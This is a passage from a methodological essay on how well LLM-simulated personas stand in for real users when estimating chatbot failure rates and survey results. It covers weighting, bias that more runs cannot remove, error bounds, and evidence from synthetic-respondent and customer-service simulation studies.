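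| The judge scores simulated and real conversations alike | Have experts score a sample of both |

A cell can contain personas and still leave out most of the people it covers. In Kim's Korean media study, the cells for ages 10 to 19 contained only 19-year-old personas. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) compared these personas with the survey's 75 real 19-year-olds instead of the whole age band. The average error fell from 22.7 to 12.6 percentage points for personas played by Gemini and from 16.1 to 11.9 points for those played by EXAONE, another language model. Kim notes that no reweighting of the available personas could have repaired the cell. An evaluator likewise cannot learn how a chatbot treats 13-year-olds from a safety test whose under-18 personas are all 17.

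The assumption about the judge matters most when someone compares simulated conversations with real ones. Suppose 10% of both kinds contain a harmful reply, and the judge catches 90% of these replies in simulated conversations but only 60% in real ones, where people write less clearly. The judge's figures would then be 9% and 6%, and the personas would look wrong even though they had produced the right rate. A difference in the judge's catch rates could also hide a real difference between the two kinds of conversation.

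No amount of persona data can test the third assumption. Hou and Wang point out that two populations can have identical profiles but different outcomes. For example, a chatbot might fail 10% of women over 65 in acute distress in one population and 40% in another. An evaluator who uses the same personas and population shares for both gets the same estimate. Distinguishing the two populations requires outcomes from real people or a justified limit on what those outcomes could be.

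Polls depend on a different assumption. *Multilevel regression with poststratification for the national level Viber/Street poll* (2020), a study of an election poll in Belarus, assumes that the analyst knows the size of each subgroup and that, within each subgroup, the people who answered are a random sample of those asked. The answers come from real people, so the doubt is about who replied. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) represents this by dividing each subgroup into respondents and nonrespondents, each with their own average.

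Suppose 60% of the people in a cell reply to a poll, and the outcome occurs in 20% of those who reply and 30% of those who don't. The true rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24%, so the poll's estimate of 20% is 4 points too low. Even if the pollster knew nothing about the nonrespondents, the true rate would have to be between 12% (if none of them had the outcome) and 52% (if all of them did). In a persona test, no real people respond, so without further assumptions the true rate in each cell could be anything from 0% to 100%. A pollster can narrow the range by persuading more people to reply, but adding personas doesn't narrow it because they provide no real outcomes.

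### When an unrealistic persona is good enough

There is a good argument that persona tests can still be a source of rates despite these limits. Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) show in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers can substitute a language model's responses for people's only if doing so leaves unchanged the population averages that determine the result. Individual responses can be wrong as long as their errors cancel out in those averages.

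Simulating users for a safety test seems easier than simulating survey respondents. A survey records the persona's own answers, while a safety test records what the chatbot does, which the persona affects only through the messages it sends. A persona with an implausible life story and the wrong political views could still be good enough if it reproduces whatever triggers the failure. An evaluator who knows the trigger can add it to the population table. The personas then don't need to produce the trigger as often as people do, because weighting can correct its frequency.

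Suppose the trigger is how openly users talk about a suicide plan. Chatbot A fails 5% of users who state a plan openly and 20% of those who only hint at one. Chatbot B fails 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. The personas state their plan openly in 60% of conversations, and real users do so in 10%. (The figures are invented.)

| | Failure rate with personas | Failure rate with real users |
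|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 11.0% | 18.5% |
| Chatbot B | 16.0% | 11.0% |

The personas are too open, which makes A look safer and B more dangerous than they are, and ranks them in the wrong order. But if the evaluator classifies the conversations by openness and weights them 10/90, the simulated results match the real ones for both chatbots, even if nothing else about the personas is realistic.

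To make this repair, the evaluator must know the trigger, measure it in both kinds of conversation and find its real frequency. The repair also requires that nothing else about the personas affects the failure rate once openness is known. Evaluators often use simulated users because they don't know what causes a chatbot to fail. The trigger can be a long exchange rather than a single feature. In SIM-VAIL, replies became more concerning as conversations went on, and each message from the simulated user was partly a reaction to the chatbot's previous reply.

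Small differences in how users respond to each message can compound over such an exchange. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice only if the user renews a request after each of five refusals. If real users try again after 50% of refusals and personas after 30%, then 3.1% of real users (0.5⁵) get the harmful advice, compared with 0.24% of personas (0.3⁵). The failure rates differ by a factor of about thirteen.

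Personas can also miss failures by being too typical. Suppose 4% of the people in a cell write in a certain way, and a chatbot fails half of them and nobody else. The cell's failure rate is 2%, but personas that all resemble the cell's typical member would show no failures, however accurately each one portrayed that member. Evaluators therefore need variety within each cell, and Gordon's demographic personas lost much of that variety.

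An evaluator who has compared personas with real users on one version of a chatbot may want to use them to test the next version before releasing it to anyone. So Hullman and colleagues go a little too far, at least for chatbot testing, when they remark that researchers who could be confident that the relevant averages were right would no longer need the simulation. However, the earlier comparison helps only if the new version fails for similar reasons. In the example, checking personas on chatbot A alone would have suggested that they understate failures, and correcting B's rate upwards would have made the estimate less accurate.

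### Why more runs do not help

With independent runs, Hou and Wang give the expected squared error of a simulated rate as

variance of one run / number of runs + bias²

More runs reduce only the first term. Suppose the true rate is 45% and the simulated rate is 50%, a bias of 5 percentage points. With 100 runs, the typical error (the square root of this sum) is 7.1 points. With 1,000 runs it is 5.2 points, and it can never fall below 5. A random sample of 99 real outcomes would also have a typical error of 5 points, so even a million runs would be no more accurate than that sample.

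The confidence interval keeps shrinking, however. Hou and Wang calculate that if someone repeated the whole simulation many times, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true 45% in 81.4% of repetitions with 100 runs and 10.9% with 1,000. The larger test is more accurate on average, but its interval is far more misleading because it has narrowed around the wrong number.

What matters is the size of the bias relative to the standard error. Hou and Wang's approximation for large samples gives these figures:

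| Bias in standard errors | Share of 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 15% |

An evaluator who plans a test with a standard error of 0.5 points therefore needs personas whose weighted failure rate is within about a quarter of a point of the real one for the interval to have roughly its stated coverage. MRP intervals have the same problem because all their posterior draws come from a model fitted to simulated users, so the spread between draws measures only uncertainty about those users.

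In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, going from 500 to 5,000 simulated poll respondents reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Repeating a test can also create false confidence. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study by Steffen Jahn and colleagues, who ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves and generated 21 synthetic datasets. The synthetic samples could reproduce their own results well without matching people's answers equally well. An evaluator who gets the same failure rate three times has learned that the simulation is stable, which is useful for comparing versions of a chatbot but is weak evidence about real users.

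### Gaps between groups

The error in the gap between two groups is the difference between their response errors:

error in the gap = (*r*₁ − *h*₁) − (*r*₂ − *h*₂)

In Hou and Wang's first example, the simulation overstates both groups' rates by 10 points, so the overall rate is wrong even after weighting. The 40-point gap between the groups is still right. In another of their examples, two equally large groups have real rates of 30% and 70%, and the simulation gives 50% for both. The overall rate is exactly right, but the simulation misses the 40-point gap. An evaluator who compared only the overall rates would find no error.

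*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) models each simulated survey answer as the pattern predictable from the persona's characteristics, multiplied by a scale factor, plus a shift in level and a small random term. A scale factor below 1 shrinks the differences between groups and one above 1 exaggerates them, while the shift moves every group equally.

This model also shows how simulated and real failure rates can match on a test's own mix of users but differ after weighting. Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of ordinary users and 30% of users in distress. With a scale factor of 0.5 and a shift of 10 points, the simulated rates are 15% and 25%. If the test divides conversations equally between the two groups, the real and simulated averages are both 20%. After weighting to a population in which 90% of users are ordinary, the real rate is 12% and the simulated rate is 16%. To check a weighted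 estimate, an evaluator should therefore compare real and simulated rates within each cell, or at least the totals at the population's mix.

Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate demographic differences. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found that models exaggerate or understate these differences depending on the topic. Ratto also found that giving every group the survey's average answer would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for each group. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, write that synthetic results in an earlier test came within four points of the population figures on frequently asked political questions, despite many subgroup errors.

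High accuracy for individuals also doesn't guarantee a correct estimate of the gap between groups. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were right 90% of the time. A regression using these labels still gave an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when a model's errors differ systematically between the groups that the regression compares. The same can happen in a persona test if its simulated teenagers are less realistic than its simulated adults.

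### Putting a limit on the error

An evaluator without real outcomes can still show how much the conclusion depends on the personas. To do this, the evaluator states how far each cell's simulated rate could plausibly be from the real one, then weights those limits by the population shares. If a cell has population share *W* and limit *b*, the error in the overall rate is at most the sum of *Wb* across cells. Hou and Wang use a bound of this kind for real outcomes from a self-selected group of people, and the same reasoning applies to personas.

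In the test with three levels of distress, suppose the rates could be off by 1 point for users in no distress, 4 points for those in moderate distress and 20 points for those in crisis:

0.97 × 1 + 0.028 × 4 + 0.002 × 20 = 1.12 points

The weighted estimate of 1.18% then becomes a range from 0.06% to 2.30%, before any allowance for chance. Almost all of the width comes from users in no distress, because they make up such a large share of users. To find how far off a gap between two groups could be, the evaluator adds the groups' limits. The failure rate was 20% for users in crisis and 1% for users in no distress, a gap of 19 points. Their limits add up to 21 points, so the real gap could be from −2 to 40 points, and the test would not establish that users in crisis fare worse.

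Limits in percentage points can be awkward for rare failures, so it may be more natural to assume that each real rate is between half and twice the simulated one. The overall rate is then between 0.59% and 2.36%, and the gap is between 8 and 39.5 points, so its direction is no longer in doubt. The conclusion changes only because the new assumption keeps the real rate for users in crisis at 10% or higher. An evaluator should therefore explain the reasons for the limits, ideally with evidence from earlier comparisons of personas and people.

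Working backward from the conclusion to the response error that would overturn it can be more informative. Suppose a company wants to claim that its chatbot fails fewer than 2% of users. If the failure rates for the other two groups are right, the claim holds as long as the real rate among users in no distress is below about 1.85%. The simulated rate is 1%, so readers can judge whether the no-distress personas could understate the real rate by that much.

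### Heuristic validation and statistical calibration

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of justifying the use of simulated people. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human results resemble each other in one setting, then treat them as interchangeable in a related setting where they have no human data. The resemblance can be, for example, effects in the same direction, a high correlation, expert approval or judges who can't tell the two apart. In statistical calibration, researchers collect human outcomes for the question they want to answer, measure the simulation's error and adjust the estimate for it.

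Most of the evidence for personas in safety tests is heuristic. For example, we can't tell from the doctors' realism ratings in SIM-VAIL whether the real failure rate is 1 or 20 percentage points away from the simulated one.

A comparison can also look impressive because it checks only one kind of error. Hullman and colleagues discuss a study of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, the simulations also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A persona test needs a similar check on conversations that go well. If an evaluator only confirms that personas reproduce known failures, personas that provoke failures in every conversation would pass.

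A model may also reproduce a published experiment's results because it memorised them, without being able to predict the results of a new one. Similarly, if the simulator's training data included widely reported cases, such as the accounts of delusions behind *Lost in Delusion*, it may play personas based on those cases better than it plays users whose conversations nobody has published.

Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic methods for exploration, where researchers use simulations to choose what to study and then test the most promising ideas on people. Stress tests that look for failures are this kind of exploration, but estimating a failure rate for real users requires the guarantees that calibration provides.

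Calibration uses a random sample of real users to correct the simulated failure rate. If a chatbot fails those users 3 percentage points more often than it fails matching personas, the evaluator adds 3 points to the simulated rate and widens the interval to reflect the uncertainty in that correction. This works even if the personas are unrealistic, because the evaluator measures their error instead of assuming it is zero. But the more weakly the personas' outcomes correlate with those of real people, the less information they add to the real sample.

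## How simulated respondents differ from real ones in surveys

Measuring response error requires outcomes from real people, and surveys are the largest source of these. Researchers give a language model, called a synthetic respondent, a persona, ask it questions that real people have answered, and compare the answers. A synthetic respondent only picks answers, whereas a simulated user has to hold a conversation, so errors in safety tests may be larger or smaller than those in surveys. Surveys still show which kinds of error occur and which ones weighting could correct.

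### The case for synthetic respondents

In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the profiles of real respondents to US election surveys. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reports that the model's answers resembled the overall pattern in various demographic groups, and that Argyle's paper introduced the term "silicon samples". Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues then used GPT-4 to predict the results of social science experiments. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that the model could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have memorised their results. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) more cautiously describes such predictions as about as good as those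 of human forecasters.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since revised to use Claude Opus 5.5, provides the best current evidence. An AI voice interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and five experiments, and repeated these measures two weeks later. The model then played each participant, using different amounts of information. Accuracy is the share of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, on which the model picked the participant's own answer.

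| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the participant wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Interviews and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of demographic profiles and the participants' own consistency. Even a random fifth of each interview gave 67.1% accuracy. However, personas in safety tests usually describe invented people, who have never given an interview. The closest equivalents in the table are the demographic profiles and the short paragraphs, which were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer.

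The extra information also didn't help with the economic games, in which participants made choices for real money. The typical error was 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. Synthetic participants came closer than real ones to the choice that earns the most. These results are a reason for caution in safety tests, because using a chatbot is also behaviour rather than opinion.

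In the experiments, the simulated effects ranked in roughly the right order by size (correlations above 0.9, though with only five experiments), but they were typically 8.2 times too large in simulations based on demographics and 4.9 times too large in those based on interviews and surveys. Weighting cannot correct this, because an effect that is five times too large in every cell is also five times too large in the weighted average.

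### Wrong averages

Verasight has compared synthetic answers with its own polls in four studies. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result. For the latest study, it drew 1,000 synthetic respondents from census records and used about 15,000 real interviews to predict each one's party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each respondent was to give each answer to 16 questions. The results were within 2.1 percentage points of the real figures on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on voting intention for Congress. The error was 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela, which happened after the model's training. The average error was 6.6 points across all 16 questions, compared with 14.5 in an earlier GPT-5.2 study of 52 questions on subjects such as health care, education and technology.

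Verasight had already raked the synthetic sample to census totals and to survey totals for political attitudes, including the combination of race and party, so the 6.6 points remained after weighting. Some of this may come from giving individual respondents the wrong attitudes, which better data could reduce, and the rest is response error.

The accurate results were on questions that pollsters ask constantly, so the model may have learned the answers from published polls. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) avoids this problem by using predictions registered before the real survey took place. Ranking 22 questions by the synthetic respondents' average answers gave roughly the same order as the real survey (correlation 0.71), but some of the averages were far off. For a question about where residents would prefer to live in three years, the predicted average was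 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the real average was 0.51. Results like these could help an evaluator decide which situations to test first, but they would be a poor basis for estimating a failure rate.

### Differences between groups

Simulated respondents can get the overall average roughly right but the differences between groups badly wrong. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. They measured how much of the variation in answers a characteristic such as political leaning explains. For confidence in banks in the US, political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation among real people but up to 67% among simulated respondents. The larger models exaggerated these differences at least as much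 as the smallest one.

Chen and colleagues also used the synthetic answers to choose which group a company or campaign should target. The models inflated the gaps between groups two to four times and picked the wrong group in 50–72% of cases. Some of these mistakes may be due to chance, since each model answered for only about 100 people per question. An evaluator looking for the group that a chatbot treats worst faces a similar choice and could protect the wrong users.

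Exaggerated differences make weighting overshoot. Suppose a chatbot fails 10% of ordinary users and 20% of users in distress, a test has equal numbers of both, and 90% of real users are ordinary. (These figures are invented.)

| | Ordinary users | Users in distress | Plain average | Weighted 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 10% | 20% | 15% | 11% |
| Personas that double the gap | 5% | 25% | 15% | 7% |

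The true rate is 11%. The plain average is 4 points too high, and the weighted rate from the personas is 4 points too low. Weighting moves the estimate in the right direction but twice as far as it should, because the size of the correction depends on the gap between the groups.

Other studies found gaps between groups that were too small. In Verasight's latest study, the average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because each party's synthetic answers were too close to an even split. These errors partly cancelled out in the total. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) likewise found that groups with substantially different opinions often received very similar synthetic answers. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard discount to the gaps between personas. Any correction would have to be based on real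 outcomes in those groups.

Giving a model a persona can make its answers less accurate, especially for small groups. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) used the US part of the World Values Survey to test how well models matched real people with and without a persona. The personas had up to eight characteristics, including age, occupation, religion and ethnicity, and the comparison covered 31 questions and more than 70,000 answers. Adding a persona did not clearly improve the match and often made it worse. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups. Both models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, are small, and the first dates from 2023, so newer ones may do better. The pattern still matters because an error in a small group barely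 affects the overall rate and is easy to miss.

### Too little variety within groups

Real people with the same profile often disagree. *Answering the persona, not the person* measured how much synthetic respondents with the same profile disagree, using a sample of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each received a description of every person and answered 15 attitude questions on that person's behalf.

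The profile explains about 19% of the variation in real people's answers, while synthetic answers depend on it much more. The table shows variation relative to the total variation among real people. Its last two rows are approximate calculations from the study's figures.

| Variation in answers | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the profile | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
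| Not explained by the profile | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Most of the variation in Gemini's answers is between profiles, while most human variation is between people who share a profile. A check of the overall spread would have found little wrong, because Gemini's total variation is close to the human total. Asking the model again doesn't restore the missing variation within profiles, because differences between repeated runs amounted to only 12% of the human variation that the profile leaves unexplained.

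A single line in the persona can largely determine the answer. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) put one question about disliking change to 31 models, each of which answered 20 times for each of 30 real respondents.

How relevant a persona said the changes at issue were to them correlated strongly with the synthetic answers (−0.72 on average) but only weakly with the answers of 263 real people (−0.14). The models answered as if a respondent who called the changes irrelevant disliked change. For 29 of the 31 models, the synthetic answers also varied less from person to person than the real ones.

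In some surveys, simulated respondents never choose certain answers that real people give. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, gave several models up to 500 personas, each with four demographic characteristics, and asked each persona to tick every option that applied. In 66 of the 128 combinations of model and option across three surveys, no persona chose the option. With two of five models, no simulated American reported visiting an emergency room, although 22.1% of real respondents did. With two of three models, no simulated German named immigration as an important issue, compared with 23% of real ones.

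Weighting can't restore an answer that no persona picks. Asking each persona for the probability of every option left no option at zero, and it reduced the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 points in the eight comparisons where respondents could tick as many options as they liked. On the German question, which allowed only two choices, this method made two of the three models less accurate until Doudkin rescaled the probabilities to fit that limit.

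Personas can also have the right severity of illness but vary too little in their symptoms. *The Average Patient* (2026) measures this variety with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that scores each of nine symptoms from 0 to 3. Its measure of diversity is the average difference between random pairs of patients with the same total score, added up over the nine symptoms. For example, one patient with a total of 9 might score 1 on every symptom, while another scores 3 on three symptoms and 0 on the rest, a difference of 12 points. If every simulated patient with a total of 9 scored 1 on every symptom, the diversity among them would be zero. A population table that divides users by total score would not reveal this problem.

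### Attitudes that fit together too neatly

People's attitudes are often inconsistent, and those of synthetic respondents are less so. *Answering the persona, not the person* measures this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent dimensions a set of answers has. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the amounts of variation along each dimension, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

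This measure has the same form as Kish's effective sample size. For 15 questions, it is 15 if the answers are unrelated and vary equally, and 1 if a single dimension determines them all. It was 9.67 for real people, 5.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) found the same pattern in 28 models by comparing their answers with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. Accounting for demographic traits weakened the links between attitudes far more for the models than for people. This suggests that the models infer many attitudes from the same few traits. Giving the models richer information narrows the gap with real people but doesn't close it. In Park and colleagues' study, the main dimension accounted for 43% of the variation with demographic personas, 24% with personas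 based on interviews and surveys, and 14% among the participants themselves.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined whether synthetic answers reveal the same types of people as real answers. The researchers built personas from the background and earlier answers of 500 members of a Dutch survey panel, and tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the members' later answers. They then grouped the real and synthetic respondents into clusters by similar answers. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two sets of clusters agreed at 0.133 in the best of 12 settings and at 0.011 or less in the other 11. The personas were least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers.

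Weighting can partly correct this if the simulation includes the unusual combinations and the evaluator knows how common they are among real people. Suppose 20% of real people have a certain combination of attitudes, but only ten of 500 synthetic respondents do. Weighting those ten up to 20% of the total would cut the effective sample size from 500 to about 188. The result would also depend heavily on whether those ten are realistic in other ways.

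### Predicting individuals

Ahn and colleagues tested whether synthetic respondents capture what distinguishes one person from another. A model can appear accurate just by predicting that most people agree with one statement and disagree with another. To remove this advantage, the researchers subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the real and the synthetic answers, then calculated how much of the remaining variation the model explained. They also scored a baseline that ignores the persona and predicts the average answer of other people.

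| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Individual variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set of 19 behavioural studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, a survey of about 2,000 Americans | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Argyle and colleagues' election surveys | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | Qwen2.5-14B, trained on other studies | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

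Accuracy is on a scale where 100 means exact agreement, and is comparable only within a row. The baseline was more accurate in every comparison, including on the data that started the field. For comparison, people's answers to the same Twin-2K-500 questions about four weeks apart imply that 61% of the individual variation is stable, and so predictable in principle. The gap was also very large in an earlier version of the paper, which had a different main analysis and put the two figures at 3% and 54%.

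Most of the stable variation in Twin-2K-500 is in how individuals answer particular questions. A person's general tendency to answer high or low accounts for 6.4% of the individual variation, and their particular response to each question accounts for 54.8%. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation. Knowing from a persona that someone is anxious and retired does little to help predict which of 49 questions they will answer unusually.

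These models are no longer current, and Park and colleagues got more encouraging results with Claude Opus 5.5. They compared each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics matched the generic answers 75% of the time and the real person's answers only 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the real person's 73% of the time, so the model was using information specific to the person.

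Weighting can't improve predictions for individuals, but a weighted failure rate can be accurate as long as the average in each cell is right. How closely each simulated person matches their real counterpart matters more when an evaluator combines simulated outcomes with real ones. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that in most comparisons in the Twin-2K data, the simulated outcomes gave very little information about individuals, even where the average effects looked plausible. When the correlation between people's real and simulated outcomes is below 0.1, the simulation can reduce the variance of an estimate by less than 1%.

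### Do the personas add anything?

If synthetic respondents are mainly good at averages, a researcher could ask the model for the averages directly. Doudkin asked each model, without any personas, what share of the population would choose each option, and averaged 20 replies. The typical error was 6.27 percentage points, compared with 12.39 for panels of personas that each chose an option, and the direct question was more accurate in all nine comparisons. When the personas gave probabilities instead, their error fell to 5.34 points, but they were more accurate than the direct question in only four of the nine comparisons. Gordon's survey at Prolific also found that estimates without personas were more accurate.

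The newest models show no consistent advantage for personas either. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses a model's accuracy as the number of real respondents it is worth:

| Model | Asked directly for shares | Average of 16 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23.2 | 22.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.0 | 7.5 |

A random sample of 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points on a question that splits the population evenly. Asking a model the same questions again hardly helps, because the errors of two runs had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96.

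Jia and colleagues' results look more favourable to personas, which came much closer to the real distribution of answers than the same model did without any information about the respondent. But their baseline asked the model each question 500 times, and a model asked this way tends to repeat the most common answer. Asking it once to estimate what share of the population would give each answer would have been a harder test.

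These findings undermine the common practice of concluding that a synthetic panel behaves like people because its totals match those of a published survey. If a model can produce the same totals without simulating anyone, a match doesn't support that conclusion, whether or not the panel has been weighted. Doudkin also tested three narrow demographic groups whose results had never been published, and neither the personas nor the direct question did better than using the national figures for each group.

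Personas are better justified in safety tests, where the outcome is the chatbot's behaviour, because asking a model to guess the chatbot's failure rate would not test the chatbot. An evaluator who has real failure rates for comparison could still include such a guess as a baseline. If the guess matches the real rates as well as the persona results do, the personas' match is little evidence that they are realistic.

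### Privacy choices and experienced users

*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) studied a subject closer to chatbot use, people's willingness to share personal data with AI systems. It used 200 participants from each of five published studies, on topics including medical chatbots, permissions for AI agents and chatbots in group chats. Nine models received information about each participant's demographics (where available), experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, then predicted the participant's answers to seven or ten questions, 9,400 answers in all. To count as correct, a prediction had to match exactly on four- and five-point scales, or come within 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

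The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time, compared with a little over 20% for random guessing. More information about the participants consistently improved the predictions, but larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference. Stated attitudes to privacy were often not the best predictor, because people who say they worry about their data may share it anyway. A simulated user that follows its persona's stated concerns too closely could therefore withhold information that a real user would give.

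Participants with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to simulate. This is a problem for a weighted evaluation because experienced users probably account for a large share of conversations. In the earlier example, heavy users were 10% of users but accounted for 62.5% of conversations. Suppose the personas understate the chatbot's failure rate by 1 percentage point for light users and 4 points for heavy users. With weights based on users, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 points too low. With weights based on conversations, it is 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 4 = 2.9 points too low. Conversation weights are the right ones for a rate per conversation, but here they more than double the response error because they give more weight to the users whom the personas represent least well.

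## How simulated users differ from real ones in conversation

A more direct test than a survey is to have real and simulated users do the same tasks with the same system and compare how often the system succeeds with each group. Most of this research is on customer service, where a computer can check whether the system did what the customer wanted.

### The same tasks with people in four countries

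*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used retail tasks from τ-bench, a popular test in which an AI agent handles requests such as exchanging a lamp or cancelling an order. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up in exactly the right state and its replies contain all the information the customer asked for. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers instead recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each person did four tasks with the same agent, GPT-4o.

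They also tested the same agent with different simulated customers. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A 9-point difference could reverse the ranking of two agents whose developers used different simulated users.

To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%. The simulated success rate across these tasks was thus 50.0% by design, while the rate with US participants was 45.2%. The gap looks small because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On the tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people. On the tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time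 with simulated customers, it succeeded in only 39.0% of conversations with people.

A measure called the expected calibration error prevents this cancellation by averaging the absolute gaps. If *s*₁, *s*₂, … are the simulated success rates at each level of difficulty, *h*₁, *h*₂, … the human ones and *w*₁, *w*₂, … the shares of human conversations, it is

*w*₁|*h*₁ − *s*₁| + *w*₂|*h*₂ − *s*₂| + …

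For US participants it was 15.1 percentage points. Part of this is an artefact of sorting tasks by their simulated results. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so the agent could probably complete some of the "0%" tasks some of the time, and it would have done better on them with new simulated customers too. This artefact cannot explain differences between groups of people, because all the groups drew their tasks from the same 18.

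Those differences were large between speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English, a variety that many Black Americans speak.

| US participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The difference in success remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Everyone in the first group was White and everyone in the second was Black, so the study cannot separate dialect from race. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

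### Weights cannot restore a missing difference

Suppose a shop wants to know how often the agent would succeed with its own customers, 80% of whom speak Standard American English and 20% African American Vernacular English. With the human success rates, the answer is

0.8 × 50.6% + 0.2 × 39.4% = 48.4%

For a shop with equal numbers of both, it is 45.0%. The simulated estimate is 50.0% for both shops, which is 1.6 points too high for the first and 5.0 points too high for the second, even though the evaluator knows the exact population shares. Weighting can correct only for differences that the personas reproduce, and the simulated customer had no dialect because Seshadri and colleagues had removed names and behavioural cues from the task instructions. An evaluator could label one cell for each dialect, but both cells would contain the same conversations, so no choice of weights would change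 the average.

Adding the missing characteristic to the persona is the obvious remedy, but it may not work. Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated customers a typical first name and a large city from each of the three other countries:

| Country | Success with people | Success with labelled simulated customers | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 46.2% | 55.6% | −7.9 points |
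| Kenya | 43.5% | 51.1% | +8.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 47.8% | +0.5 points |

All three simulated rates were still too high. They varied by four to seven points from run to run, so some of the differences may be noise. The researchers saw no obvious national turns of phrase in the conversations, which suggests that the label changed how the simulated customers were described more than how they wrote.

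Research on whether simulated users reproduce other group differences is mixed. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a study by Chen in which simulated customers showed smaller differences between groups than real customers did, and one by Kirk and colleagues in which participants and their simulated twins showed similar slopes. An evaluator therefore has to check each difference that the weights depend on.

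### Customers who are too easy to serve

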